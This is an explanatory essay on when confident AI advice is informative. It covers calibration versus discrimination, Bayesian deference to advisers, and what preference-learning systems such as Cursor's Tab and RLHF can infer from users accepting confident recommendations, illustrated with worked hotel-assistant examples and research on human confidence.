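# When confident AI advice is informative: calibrated confidence, rational deference and learning preferences from acceptance

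## What is in dispute when a user accepts confident advice?

People who give advice usually show how sure they are. A doctor says a rash is "almost certainly" harmless, a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80%, or a colleague hesitates before naming a restaurant. Listeners tend to take advice more readily when the adviser sounds confident. AI systems now give a great deal of advice, and they also sound more sure at some times than at others. Many developers record which recommendations people take and use this to infer what those people want.

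This last step belongs to preference learning, the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour. Confident wording complicates the inference. A user may accept a confident recommendation because it suits her or because it sounds certain, and the record looks the same in both cases. Whether she was right to accept the advice is a separate question from how much anyone can learn from her choice about what she wants. Much of the disagreement over confident AI advice comes from treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other.

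### How systems learn from accepted advice

The plainest case is Cursor, an AI code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses acceptances and rejections to train the feature by reinforcement learning, a method that pushes a model towards outputs with higher numerical rewards. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In Jain's simplified illustration, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the user will accept with probability *p*, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The model produced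 by this kind of reinforcement learning made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The reward in the illustration depends on whether the user pressed the key, regardless of why she pressed it.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor also measures slower signs of whether users approve, such as whether the agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. An edit that stays is better evidence than a keystroke, because the programmer has had time to find out whether it works.

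Recommenders for places, films or shops can use a similar feedback loop. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a simulation in which travellers receive a suggestion for a leisure trip, follow it with some probability, and then give a like or dislike that updates the platform's model of them. The platform gets this feedback only from accepted suggestions, so anything that raises acceptance, including confident wording, would also affect which places it gets evidence about.

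For chat assistants, much of the evidence about what users want comes from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score answers, developers train a reward model to predict those judgements, and the assistant is then trained to produce answers with high predicted scores. A rating commits a person to less than an acceptance does, because the rater does not have to act on the answer. But in both cases, a preference is inferred from a favourable response. A preference signal is any behaviour that a learning system treats as evidence of what the user wants, whether or not it is good evidence.

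### Two hotel assistants

In an example with invented numbers, two AI assistants each recommend a hotel as quiet 100 times. Assistant A uses "I'm sure" to mean 90% confidence and "I think" to mean 60%. Assistant B has only one phrase.

| Assistant | Wording | Recommendations | Hotel really was quiet | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "I'm sure" | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| A | "I think" | 50 | 30 | 60% |
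| A | both together | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| B | "I'm sure" | 100 | 75 | 75% |

The assistants are equally accurate over the whole hundred, but they differ in their confidence cues. A confidence cue is anything in the advice that a listener takes as a sign of how sure the adviser is. Here the cue is a phrase, but it can also be a percentage, a brisk tone, or the lack of any hedge.

Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A is perfectly calibrated because its 90% claims are right nine times in ten and its 60% claims six times in ten. If B's "I'm sure" also means 90%, B overstates its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

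Discrimination is how well an adviser's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A said "I'm sure" with 45 of its 75 correct recommendations (60%) and 5 of its 25 mistakes (20%). Hearing the phrase from A is therefore a reason to think that this particular hotel is quiet, and the likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, measures how strong that reason is. B says "I'm sure" with every recommendation, right or wrong, so a traveller learns nothing more about the hotel from hearing the phrase.

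An assistant can have one of these properties without the other. If B instead said "I'm 75% sure" about every hotel, its calibration would be perfect, but its discrimination would still be zero. The traveller would know how often the assistant is right overall, which is useful, but not which hotels to check for herself.

Deference is moving one's belief or choice towards the advice because the adviser gave it. Acceptance is the observed choice to take the recommendation. The traveller can accept without deferring if she had already settled on that hotel. She can also defer without accepting if she believes the adviser that the hotel is quiet but finds it too expensive. A booking log records acceptances, but a developer has to infer deference.

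### Why confident wording is under suspicion

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to spot factual errors in them. Raters presumably want correct answers, so their ratings are a poor guide to what they want if they reward an assistant for sounding sure when it is wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, list this preference for assertive answers among several known biases in ratings. They analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people who had first stated which qualities mattered to them. Features that the survey never asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities people had said they cared about. The analysis did not single out confidence, but it makes it more plausible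 that the manner of an answer affects its rating.

The bias may depend less on emphatic language than one would guess. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared the scores a reward model gave to plain statements, statements with a strengthener (a phrase such as "I'm certain") and statements with a hedge. Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human judgements used to train such models, strengtheners were slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected. Raters seem to penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. A plain "It's quiet" about a hotel could therefore persuade a user as much as "I'm sure it's quiet", and a learning system that checked only for emphatic phrases would miss this.

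This would matter little if confident wording went with accuracy. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether it does in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They asked three models from 2024 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When the models used strong wording, Llama-3.1-70B was wrong 39% of the time and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B 49% of the time. Both were about as accurate when they expressed doubt, which makes them much like Assistant B. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly worded answers and was slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, which makes it a little closer to Assistant A. Rathi and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on confident wording in every language they studied.

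### Three readings of one booking

A traveller books a hotel after Assistant A tells her, "I'm sure it's quiet." If the assistant had said "I think it's quiet", she would have booked somewhere else. What should a system that learns from her bookings conclude?

One view, the distortion view, is that the system should give the booking less weight as evidence of what she wants, because the wording influenced it. The building, the price and the street were the same under either wording, so if two words can reverse her choice, the booking reflects those words as well as her taste. Economists call changes in choice that follow a change in description framing effects. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, note that such effects cast doubt on what economists infer about people's welfare from their choices. They also show how, under certain assumptions, economists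 can still recover the preferences of people who choose the same option under every frame. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, propose a cautious rule under which, roughly, option X ranks above option Y only if the person never picks Y when X is available. If the traveller picks one hotel under "I'm sure" and its rival under "I think", the rule ranks neither above the other.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply a similar standard to AI training data. They argue that a genuine preference should survive an equivalent rewording, and that responses that fail such tests should be excluded, given less weight or at least treated with caution. In their analysis, removing the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That figure shows how much the filter matters, but not whether the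 filtered verdicts are closer to what people value. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their recorded preferences.

More data will not necessarily help either. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe a preference label as a record of a judgement made in particular circumstances. They note that random influences on these judgements tend to average out over many labels, but a consistent bias in one direction does not. They hypothesise that stress among annotators causes such a bias. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that always sounds sure, because any effect its confidence has on users' acceptance would also persist.

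Defenders of the traveller argue that Assistant A's wording carries information. When A says "I'm sure", the chance of a quiet night is 90%, and when it says "I think", the chance is 60%. On this rational-deference view, treating the two phrases alike would throw away good information, so there is no distortion to remove. In *Framing provides reasons*, Levy (2022) argues that even in framing effects generally regarded as irrational, the frame can work as implicit testimony, and that a rational person adjusts her preferences to testimony. The hotel case doesn't need the argument to go that far, because A's testimony is explicit. Similarly, a diner who orders the fish because the waiter praised it has not been tricked, even if she would otherwise have had the lamb.

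Some experimental evidence suggests that people do respond to confidence in this discriminating way when the cues allow it. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), experimenters placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. Acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones hardly changed. In another condition, the AI's own uncertainty estimate determined where the hedges went, and some landed on correct answers. Acceptance of those answers dropped from 87% to 49%, although the differences in that condition were not statistically significant. Users seem to have responded to hedges in much the same way in both conditions, which differed in whether the hedges were in the right places.

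The rational-deference view is most convincing for Assistant A. It is harder to defend for B, though B's users are not necessarily being foolish. Deference is warranted when it is no stronger than the listener's evidence about the adviser supports, and a traveller on her first visit has not seen a table of a hundred recommendations. She may reasonably take "I'm sure" at face value and still be misled. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) model acceptance as depending on the AI's reported confidence and the user's confidence in her own judgement, and they warn that this influence does not necessarily lead people to accept the right advice.

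A third position, the limited-evidence view, is that A's traveller reasoned well but her choice is limited evidence of what she wants, because it also depended on her beliefs, which A's confidence changed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short route along a cliff edge or a long one well away from it. A labeller who thinks the car will drive flawlessly prefers the short route, and one who doubts it prefers the long route, though both want the car to arrive quickly and in one piece. The paper also reports a study with human participants in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed the preferences they expressed. Those beliefs were about the agent being trained rather than a piece of advice, but the learner faces the same kind of problem in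 both cases.

Trust in the adviser also varies from person to person. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants gave the AI's recommendation about 0.03 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every ten points more accurate they believed it to be. A light sleeper who would pay double for silence and a traveller who mildly prefers it would both sensibly accept Assistant A's recommendation at 90% confidence and an ordinary price. Their bookings would look identical in the log, so a system that inferred the same love of quiet from both would be wrong about at least one of them.

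Such a booking does reveal something about the user's preferences. A's confidence about quiet would not have swayed her if she had no interest in it, so its effect on her is some evidence that she does. But the system can use that evidence only if it has some idea of what she would have done if A had said "I think", and a log with a single booking does not contain that information.

The distortion view and the rational-deference view both tend to assume that a choice made without error clearly shows what the chooser wants. Their dispute depends on this assumption, which the limited-evidence view rejects. A developer who holds the distortion view will discount acceptances of confident advice from both A and B. One who holds the rational-deference view will give full weight to acceptances of A's advice and worry about acceptances of B's. On the limited-evidence view, A's good calibration settles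 whether the traveller should have listened, but the developer still has to separate what the traveller believed from what she wanted.

One way to settle this is to wait and see whether she enjoyed her stay. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI home-search tools, recommends a similar approach, treating a high acceptance rate followed by low satisfaction as the mark of overreliance. This should work tolerably well for noise at night, because a hotel is either loud or not, but it is less reliable for matters of taste. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), listeners were told before each piece of music whether a recommender predicted that they would like it. The predictions shifted the ratings they gave after listening, particularly when they trusted the system.

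## How much should a rational listener infer from expressed confidence?

On the rational-deference view, Assistant A's "I'm sure" gives the traveller a reason to book, and the strength of that reason depends on A's record. Because a hotel is either quiet or not, she can calculate that strength exactly.

### Measuring a cue with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest with odds. Odds of 3:1 mean three chances of being right for every chance of being wrong, which is a probability of 75%. To update, the listener multiplies:

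new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A was right about 75 hotels in 100, so before the traveller hears any phrase, her odds that a recommendation is right are 3:1. A says "I'm sure" with 60% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones, so the phrase has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and raises the odds to 9:1, or 90%. A says "I think" with the remaining 40% of its right recommendations and 80% of its wrong ones, so that phrase has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and lowers the odds to 1.5:1, or 60%. These percentages match the table of the two assistants, but the calculation separates what the traveller already knew from what the phrase added. For B, "I'm sure" has a ratio of 1, so her odds stay at 3:1.

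A cue is informative if its ratio differs from 1, and merely persuasive if its ratio is 1 but it still raises acceptance. This test needs only two rates and doesn't depend on the adviser's tone or sincerity. The rates are specific to a subject, so an assistant's "I'm sure" might be informative about noise but not about breakfast.

A's "I'm sure" is informative only because A sometimes says "I think" instead. A uses each phrase half the time, so the traveller's confidence after hearing A averages 75% (the mean of 90% and 60%), the same as before. An adviser's choice of words cannot raise a rational listener's confidence on average, because the decrease from one phrase offsets the increase from the other.

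An informative cue can also be useless to a particular person. Suppose the traveller values a quiet night at 1 and a noisy one at 0, and could stay at a dull chain hotel worth 0.7 for certain. If B advises her, she follows every recommendation and averages 0.75. If A advises her, she follows the "I'm sure" recommendations, which are worth 0.9, and otherwise goes to the chain hotel, so she averages 0.8. But if the chain hotel were worth only 0.5, she would follow A whichever phrase it used and average 0.75, the same as with B. The cue helps her only when the chain hotel is worth between 0.6 and 0.9.

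### Calibration without discrimination, and the reverse

A cue can be calibrated without being informative, as with the assistant that was "75% sure" about every hotel. That assistant lacks refinement, a concept that *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces to the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg. A weather forecaster who says only 0% or 100% and is never wrong has the most refinement possible.

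Calibration isn't necessary either. Suppose Assistant C says "99%" wherever A would say 90%, and "85%" wherever A would say 60%, so it is badly overconfident. C still says "99%" for 60% of its right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 3, the same as A's. A traveller who knows C's record can treat "99%" as 90% and "85%" as 60%, and she ends up with the same beliefs that A would have given her. She could do the same if C used two colours instead of numbers.

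The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, separates the two properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a quiet hotel as 1 and a noisy one as 0, so lower is better. It equals a constant, here 0.1875, plus a term for poor calibration, minus a term called resolution, which is larger when the forecasts better separate right answers from wrong ones.

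| Adviser | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 90% or 60% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1650 |
| Always 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| C: 99% or 85% | 0.0353 | 0.0225 | 0.2003 |
| B: "I'm sure", meaning 90% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2100 |

The score puts C below the assistant that always says 75%. For a traveller who knows both records, this is the wrong way round, because only C can help her choose between hotels. The ranking makes more sense for a traveller who takes the numbers at face value. If her chain hotel is worth 0.8, C's figures will send her to every hotel it recommends, for an average of 0.75, and she would have done better to ignore it. So calibration lets a listener use the numbers without first studying the adviser. Even that may be too much to expect of actual listeners. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* that calibrating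 a classifier did not by itself bring non-experts' decisions into line with its predictions.

Calibration and resolution can also change independently in people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with a classifier that was right 94% of the time, and the experimenters showed each novice its output as either its original, overly cautious probabilities, recalibrated probabilities, or categories alone. When the novices later worked without the classifier, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, but their resolution rose by just 0.010, not credibly more than in the other groups. They seem to have learned mostly to be less extreme. The paper notes that if a person shrinks every judgement towards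 50% by a common rule, recalibration undoes the change. The same applies to Assistant C, except that its judgements are shifted away from 50%.

The statistician David Blackwell proposed a stricter way to compare advisers. In his sense, one adviser is more informative than another if nobody would do better with the second, whatever decision they faced. A is more informative than the always-75% assistant by this standard, as the chain-hotel figures suggest. But *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) notes that the ordering covers only perfectly calibrated predictors. C's numbers therefore have to be translated into A's before C can be compared this way.

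Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this translation. They gave 200 participants an AI whose confidence was reasonable, too high, too low or reversed, meaning that high confidence signalled a probably wrong answer. In every version, confidence differed by the same amount between right and wrong answers, and an ideal observer could have told the two apart 97% of the time. After 50 rounds, participants correctly judged 87% of the overconfident AI's answers and 86% of the reasonable one's, but only 69% of the reversed one's. They got immediate feedback after every answer, which a traveller does not get.

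### When the listener does not know the record

A first-time user has to allow that "I'm sure" may mean nothing. Suppose she knows that A and B are each right about 75% of hotels, thinks she is equally likely to be using either, and hears "I'm sure".

Hearing "I'm sure" is also evidence about which assistant is speaking. B always says it and A says it half the time, so B is now twice as likely as A to be the speaker. Her probability that the hotel is quiet should therefore be 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 75% = 80%. A simple average of 90% and 75% gives 82.5%, which is slightly too high because it ignores this evidence. The likelihood ratio also gives 80%, since "I'm sure" comes with 80% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones across the two assistants, and a ratio of 4/3 turns odds of 3:1 into 4:1.

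If she hears "I think" instead, she knows that she is dealing with A, and she should drop to 60%. Uncertainty about the record lowers the ratio for "I'm sure" from 3 to 4/3 but leaves the hedge at full strength. This may bear on the finding in *Relying on the Unreliable* that reward models penalised hedges far more than they rewarded emphasis. It would be reasonable for raters who suspect that many advisers always sound sure to show this pattern, though it doesn't follow that the actual raters were reasoning this way.

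She can learn a lot about which assistant she is using before she checks any hotels. Each "I'm sure" doubles the odds that it is B. After six in a row, the chance that it is A has fallen to 1 in 65, and she should be only slightly more than 75% confident in the sixth claim. She can also learn from outcomes. If the first hotel it confidently recommends turns out to be noisy, the chance that she is using A drops to 1 in 6, because B makes confident mistakes five times as often as A.

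Her 80% confidence was warranted even if the assistant was in fact B, whose record supports only 75%. All of this assumes that the record she learns about will continue to hold, which is doubtful if an adviser gains from being believed and chooses its wording for effect.

### Evidence of the listener's own

Users of an AI system often know something relevant themselves. Suppose the traveller sees on a city map that the hotel has roadworks outside, and roadworks are four times as common outside noisy hotels as outside quiet ones. This divides her odds that the hotel is quiet by four. After A's "I'm sure", those odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69%. After B's, they fall from 3:1 to 3:4, or 43%. If she books whenever the hotel is more likely than not to be quiet, she now books after A's "I'm sure" but not after B's.

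The multiplication is valid only if her evidence is independent of A's among quiet hotels and among noisy ones. Within each group, roadworks must be as common where A says "I'm sure" as where it says "I think". If A has already taken the roadworks into account, they add no new information and she should stay at 90%. Lowering her estimate to 69% would count the same fact twice. An assistant that offers only a recommendation and a confidence phrase leaves her to guess whether it has already considered the roadworks.

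### The expert-deference principle

Philosophers have tried to say what complete deference to an adviser would amount to. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines treating someone as an expert as follows. For any proposition H on the subject, and any set of probabilities P′ that the adviser might have,

P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H)

If the forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, then so is the listener's. In the hotel example, the traveller expects nine in ten of the claims A makes at 90% to be true, which is calibration from the listener's side. She can treat A as an expert in this sense but not C, although she learns as much from C. The principle covers only when she may copy an adviser's number, and she can also learn from numbers she should not copy.

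Elga points out that complete deference has two parts, trust in the adviser's information and trust in her judgement, and either can fail. A forecaster who is drunk may have excellent data. A sober one may lack a fact that the listener has. In Elga's example, the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5% because she doesn't know that the listener has been secretly seeding the clouds. The listener should then believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew. Elga calls this treating the adviser as a guru:

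P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is the listener's extra information. This rule handles the roadworks whether or not A had already counted them, because the traveller asks what A would conclude with the roadworks included. With a conversational AI system she can often find out, by typing the fact in and asking again.

Elga thinks experts and gurus are rare. If the forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, a sensible listener would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, since listeners can't be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. Both points apply to the traveller who doesn't know whether she has A or B.

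Elga's guru rule resembles an earlier proposal about objective chance. David Lewis's Principal Principle, as Gallow states it, is that if the chance of something is *n*, your probability for it should also be *n*, unless you have an extraordinary form of evidence. This leads to contradiction on some theories of chance, and in 1994 Ned Hall argued for a modified version in which you defer to the chances only after adding information they leave out. Many philosophers thought having to modify the principle was a serious problem for those theories, but Hall disputed this in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004).

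The contradiction arises for any expert who is modest, meaning unsure whether its own opinions are the ones to trust. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Deference Done Better*. If you suppose that a particular set of opinions is the expert's, then on that supposition you are certain that it is. The modest expert isn't certain of this, so you cannot adopt all of its opinions, and the simple principle, usually called Reflection, fails.

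Under New Reflection, the modification that Hall and others favoured, you adopt the opinions that the expert would hold after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. Suppose there are two possibilities, and an adviser always gives 80% to the false one. If the adviser learned that it was the expert, it could work out which possibility is true, so a listener at 50–50 can count as deferring to it under New Reflection, even though she would lose every bet she let it place for her.

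Under their own proposal, Value, you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's probabilities decide as by using your own. They compare this to granting power of attorney. They prove that Value is equivalent to Total Trust, which requires that, for any quantity, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*.

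With Value, we can say how much miscalibration a listener can tolerate. One of their examples amounts to a forecaster who is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of no rain on another quarter, and is right every time. On the remaining days it says 60%, and it rains on half of them. A listener who would otherwise put the chance of rain at 50% shouldn't adopt the 60% forecast. She should still let the forecaster make every decision that depends only on rain, because the benefit of its correct forecasts on the days it is certain outweighs its small error on the others. Assistant C fails the same test, because letting it decide is worse than ignoring it when the chain hotel is worth 0.8. The traveller should therefore listen to C, but correct its numbers for miscalibration before acting on them.

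Most of this theory concerns deference on every question at once, but almost nobody defers to an AI system that way. Dorst and colleagues observe that you defer to the forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They define versions of their principles for single subjects, but leave open whether Value and Total Trust are still equivalent in those versions.

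A listener with two advisers faces a different limit, because she generally cannot defer to each of them and also average their figures. Suppose that three-quarters of the hotels in a town are quiet, and that two assistants with A's record and independent errors both say "I'm sure" that the same hotel is quiet. Averaging their figures gives 90%, but the correct figure is 96%, because the odds start at 3 to 1 and each "I'm sure" triples them, which makes them 27 to 1. *How to serve two epistemic masters* discusses a proof by Gallow that the problem with averaging is general. Suppose that neither of two forecasters ever goes below 1%. When the first says 1% and the second says something higher, their average is above 1%. So unless the listener is sure that they agree, her overall probability when the first forecaster says 1% must be above 1%, which means that she is not deferring to the first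 forecaster.

### Calibrated confidence that a rational user cannot use well

The traveller who saw the roadworks needed to know whether her evidence was independent of A's. If it isn't, good calibration may not help her much. Suppose the hundred hotels break down like this:

| | No roadworks | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| A says "I'm sure" | 44 of 45 quiet (98%) | 1 of 5 quiet (20%) |
| A says "I think" | 25 of 41 quiet (61%) | 5 of 9 quiet (56%) |

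A is as well calibrated as before, with 45 of its 50 "I'm sure" hotels quiet and 30 of the other 50. Roadworks, taken alone, still have a ratio of 1/4. But among hotels with roadworks outside, the ones A is sure about are less likely to be quiet than the others. Perhaps A is surest about big hotels with hundreds of old reviews, and these stand on main roads, where the digging is loudest. A traveller who multiplied the two ratios would give a confidently recommended hotel with roadworks outside a 69% chance of being quiet, when the true figure is 20%.

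Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that such cases are a general problem for yes-or-no predictions and decisions. They assume that a rational user is monotone: if she would act at given levels of the AI's confidence and her own, she would also act if either were higher. They show that in infinitely many situations every monotone way of deciding is worse than the best one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is higher when the outcome is more likely. If the traveller wants to book whenever the chance of quiet is above 40%, she should book every hotel in the table except the five where A is sure and there are roadworks. No monotone traveller can do that, because she would have to trust A more when it is hesitant than when it is sure. The loss in this example is small, about one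 quiet night in a hundred.

This happens because calibration is an average. A's 90% is correct across all the hotels it is sure about, but it need not be correct for the ones with roadworks. A better model won't necessarily fix this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can persist even when the AI's confidence is the true probability given everything the AI can see, because the user can see something the AI can't.

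They propose a further requirement, human-alignment, which says that the chance of the outcome must not fall when either the AI's confidence or the user's rises and the other does not fall. If this holds exactly, some monotone policy is optimal, and if it holds approximately, the loss is at most proportional to the size of the violation. One way to achieve it is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the hotel case, A would first ask about roadworks and then say 98%, 20%, 61% or 56%.

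It is less clear how much alignment matters in practice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people in four tasks, including dating paintings and guessing incomes from census data. They measured performance as the chance that a randomly chosen positive case received higher confidence than a randomly chosen negative one. People with AI advice beat the AI alone in only one task, recognising American cities, where alignment was also best. That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. Alignment was worst in the census task, yet people with advice almost equalled the AI there (79.9% against 80.0%). They fell further behind it in the painting task (82.0% against 86.7%), where alignment was much better. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urge caution because they compared different tasks and did not vary alignment within one.

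*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) varied alignment in an experiment with 703 people. Participants guessed the colour of a card picked from a pile of 65. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability of red and could revise. The real share of red was always a little above or below the AI's figure, and the 21 cards gave participants a clue about which it was. For one group, the experimenters rigged this clue so that it tended to mislead, which made alignment worse. In games where people's first guess was poor, the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

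That is a large effect, but the rigging changed the participants' own information as well as how it fitted with the AI's, and people with misleading cards might do worse for that reason alone. A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison, because its members saw cards rigged in the same way and the experimenters adjusted only the AI's figures, by multicalibration. The largest alignment violation shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants settled on the best guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. So correcting the AI's confidence for what users already know seems to help, but only a little in this experiment.

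Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn to use an adviser. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) measure learning by regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy. Without alignment, regret over *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to √(*H* × *B* × *T*) in the worst case, where *H* and *B* are the numbers of confidence levels that the human and the AI use. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret to the order of √(*H* × *T* log *T*), which doesn't depend on *B*. For each level of her own confidence, the user then needs to learn only the threshold above which to trust the AI. If the AI reports whole percentages, she would otherwise have to learn about a hundred values separately. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also ran learning algorithms on data from two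 earlier studies with human participants, and found that assuming perfect alignment could help even when alignment was only approximate.

These results assume that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, whatever she chose. A doctor who starts an antibiotic before the lab results arrive will later see whether it was the right one, but a traveller who turns down a recommended hotel never learns whether it was quiet.

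## Does human confidence track accuracy, and do listeners notice when it does not?

The traveller in the hotel example knew her assistant's record, or at least the two records it might have. Most people who take advice know much less, and have to rely on how accurate other people have usually been when they sounded confident. Whether it is reasonable to trust a confident stranger therefore depends partly on whether people tend to sound surer when they are right.

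### Confidence between people who want the same thing

In 1995 Thomas and McFadyen proposed that a "confidence heuristic" helps people share knowledge. Speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of what they know, and listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ben knows nothing about either place, but Ava's sister has eaten at both. If Ava sounds sure, Ben does well to follow her even if she never mentions her sister. This works because they both want a good dinner, so it would not work with a used-car dealer, who gains from the sale however long the car lasts.

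Pulford and colleagues tested both halves of the heuristic on pairs of students. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness that their partner could not see. On the key trials, one likeness was good and the other resembled nobody in particular. The partners talked for up to two minutes and then chose separately. They earned 40p each if both picked the culprit, 20p each if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. In two later experiments, students did a simpler task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third.

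The researchers had tried the materials on other volunteers to find out how well people did alone. The confidence figures here are approximate and combine people's confidence in right and wrong answers.

| Task | Evidence | Correct when judging alone | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (nine options) | Strong | 73% | 65% |
| Faces (nine options) | Weak | 7% | 37% |
| Shapes (two options) | Strong | 91% | 86% |
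| Shapes (two options) | Weak | 53% | 74% |

People with better evidence were more confident, so confidence was informative. It was also badly calibrated, since volunteers who were practically guessing about the shapes still reported 74% confidence. That would mislead anyone who treated the number as the chance of being right, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know which of two partners has the better evidence.

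Pairs usually settled on the better-informed partner's choice. With faces, they did so in 61% of trials and settled on the other partner's choice in 32%. With shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%. In the third experiment, pairs who talked face to face and pairs who used instant messaging had almost the same results, so the effect does not seem to depend on facial expressions or tone of voice.

Many of the conversations about shapes hardly mentioned confidence; one partner proposed an answer and the other agreed. Students answered first in 73% of trials when they had the strong evidence and 27% when they had the weak evidence, so answering first had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 as a sign of better evidence. But students who often answered first also tended to prevail when their evidence was weak. If an adviser answered equally quickly whatever it knew, its quick answers would be persuasive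 without being informative.

These experiments are better evidence that knowledge produces confidence than that confidence persuades. The researchers varied the evidence rather than the confidence, and they asked how confident people were only after the discussion. In the face task, a student with a good likeness could persuade her partner by describing the suspect's ears as well as by sounding confident. The shapes gave students much less to describe, so confidence is a more likely explanation in that task. The payments also gave a student who privately doubted her partner a reason to go along, since a pair earned 20p for agreeing on a wrong answer and nothing for disagreeing. Her choice would count as acceptance even though she had not deferred in her beliefs.

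### Eyewitness confidence

Jurors are in a harder position than Ben because a witness may testify long after first expressing a level of confidence. In some cases that ended in wrongful convictions, witnesses had been unsure at the police line-up but were certain by the trial. The American legal system increasingly accepted that an eyewitness's confidence reveals little about accuracy.

Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argued that this pessimism was reasonable when police procedures were poor but is no longer justified in general. They found that confidence and accuracy are strongly related under what they call pristine conditions, in which the line-up is fair, the officer running it does not influence the witness, and the witness states her confidence straight away. When the line-up is unfair, even a highly confident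 identification is much less reliable.

If a line-up is unfair because only one man fits the witness's description, she may pick him confidently whether or not he is guilty, and the likelihood ratio of her confidence falls towards 1. Encouragement after she picks can have a similar effect, since an officer who says "good, that's our suspect" can make a mistaken witness as sure as a correct one.

Wixted and his co-authors examined 348 photo line-ups that Houston police ran in real cases in 2013. KPBS reported that they found that the more confident a witness was at the first identification, the more accurate the identification was. Researchers can only estimate accuracy in such data, because they cannot be certain which suspects were guilty.

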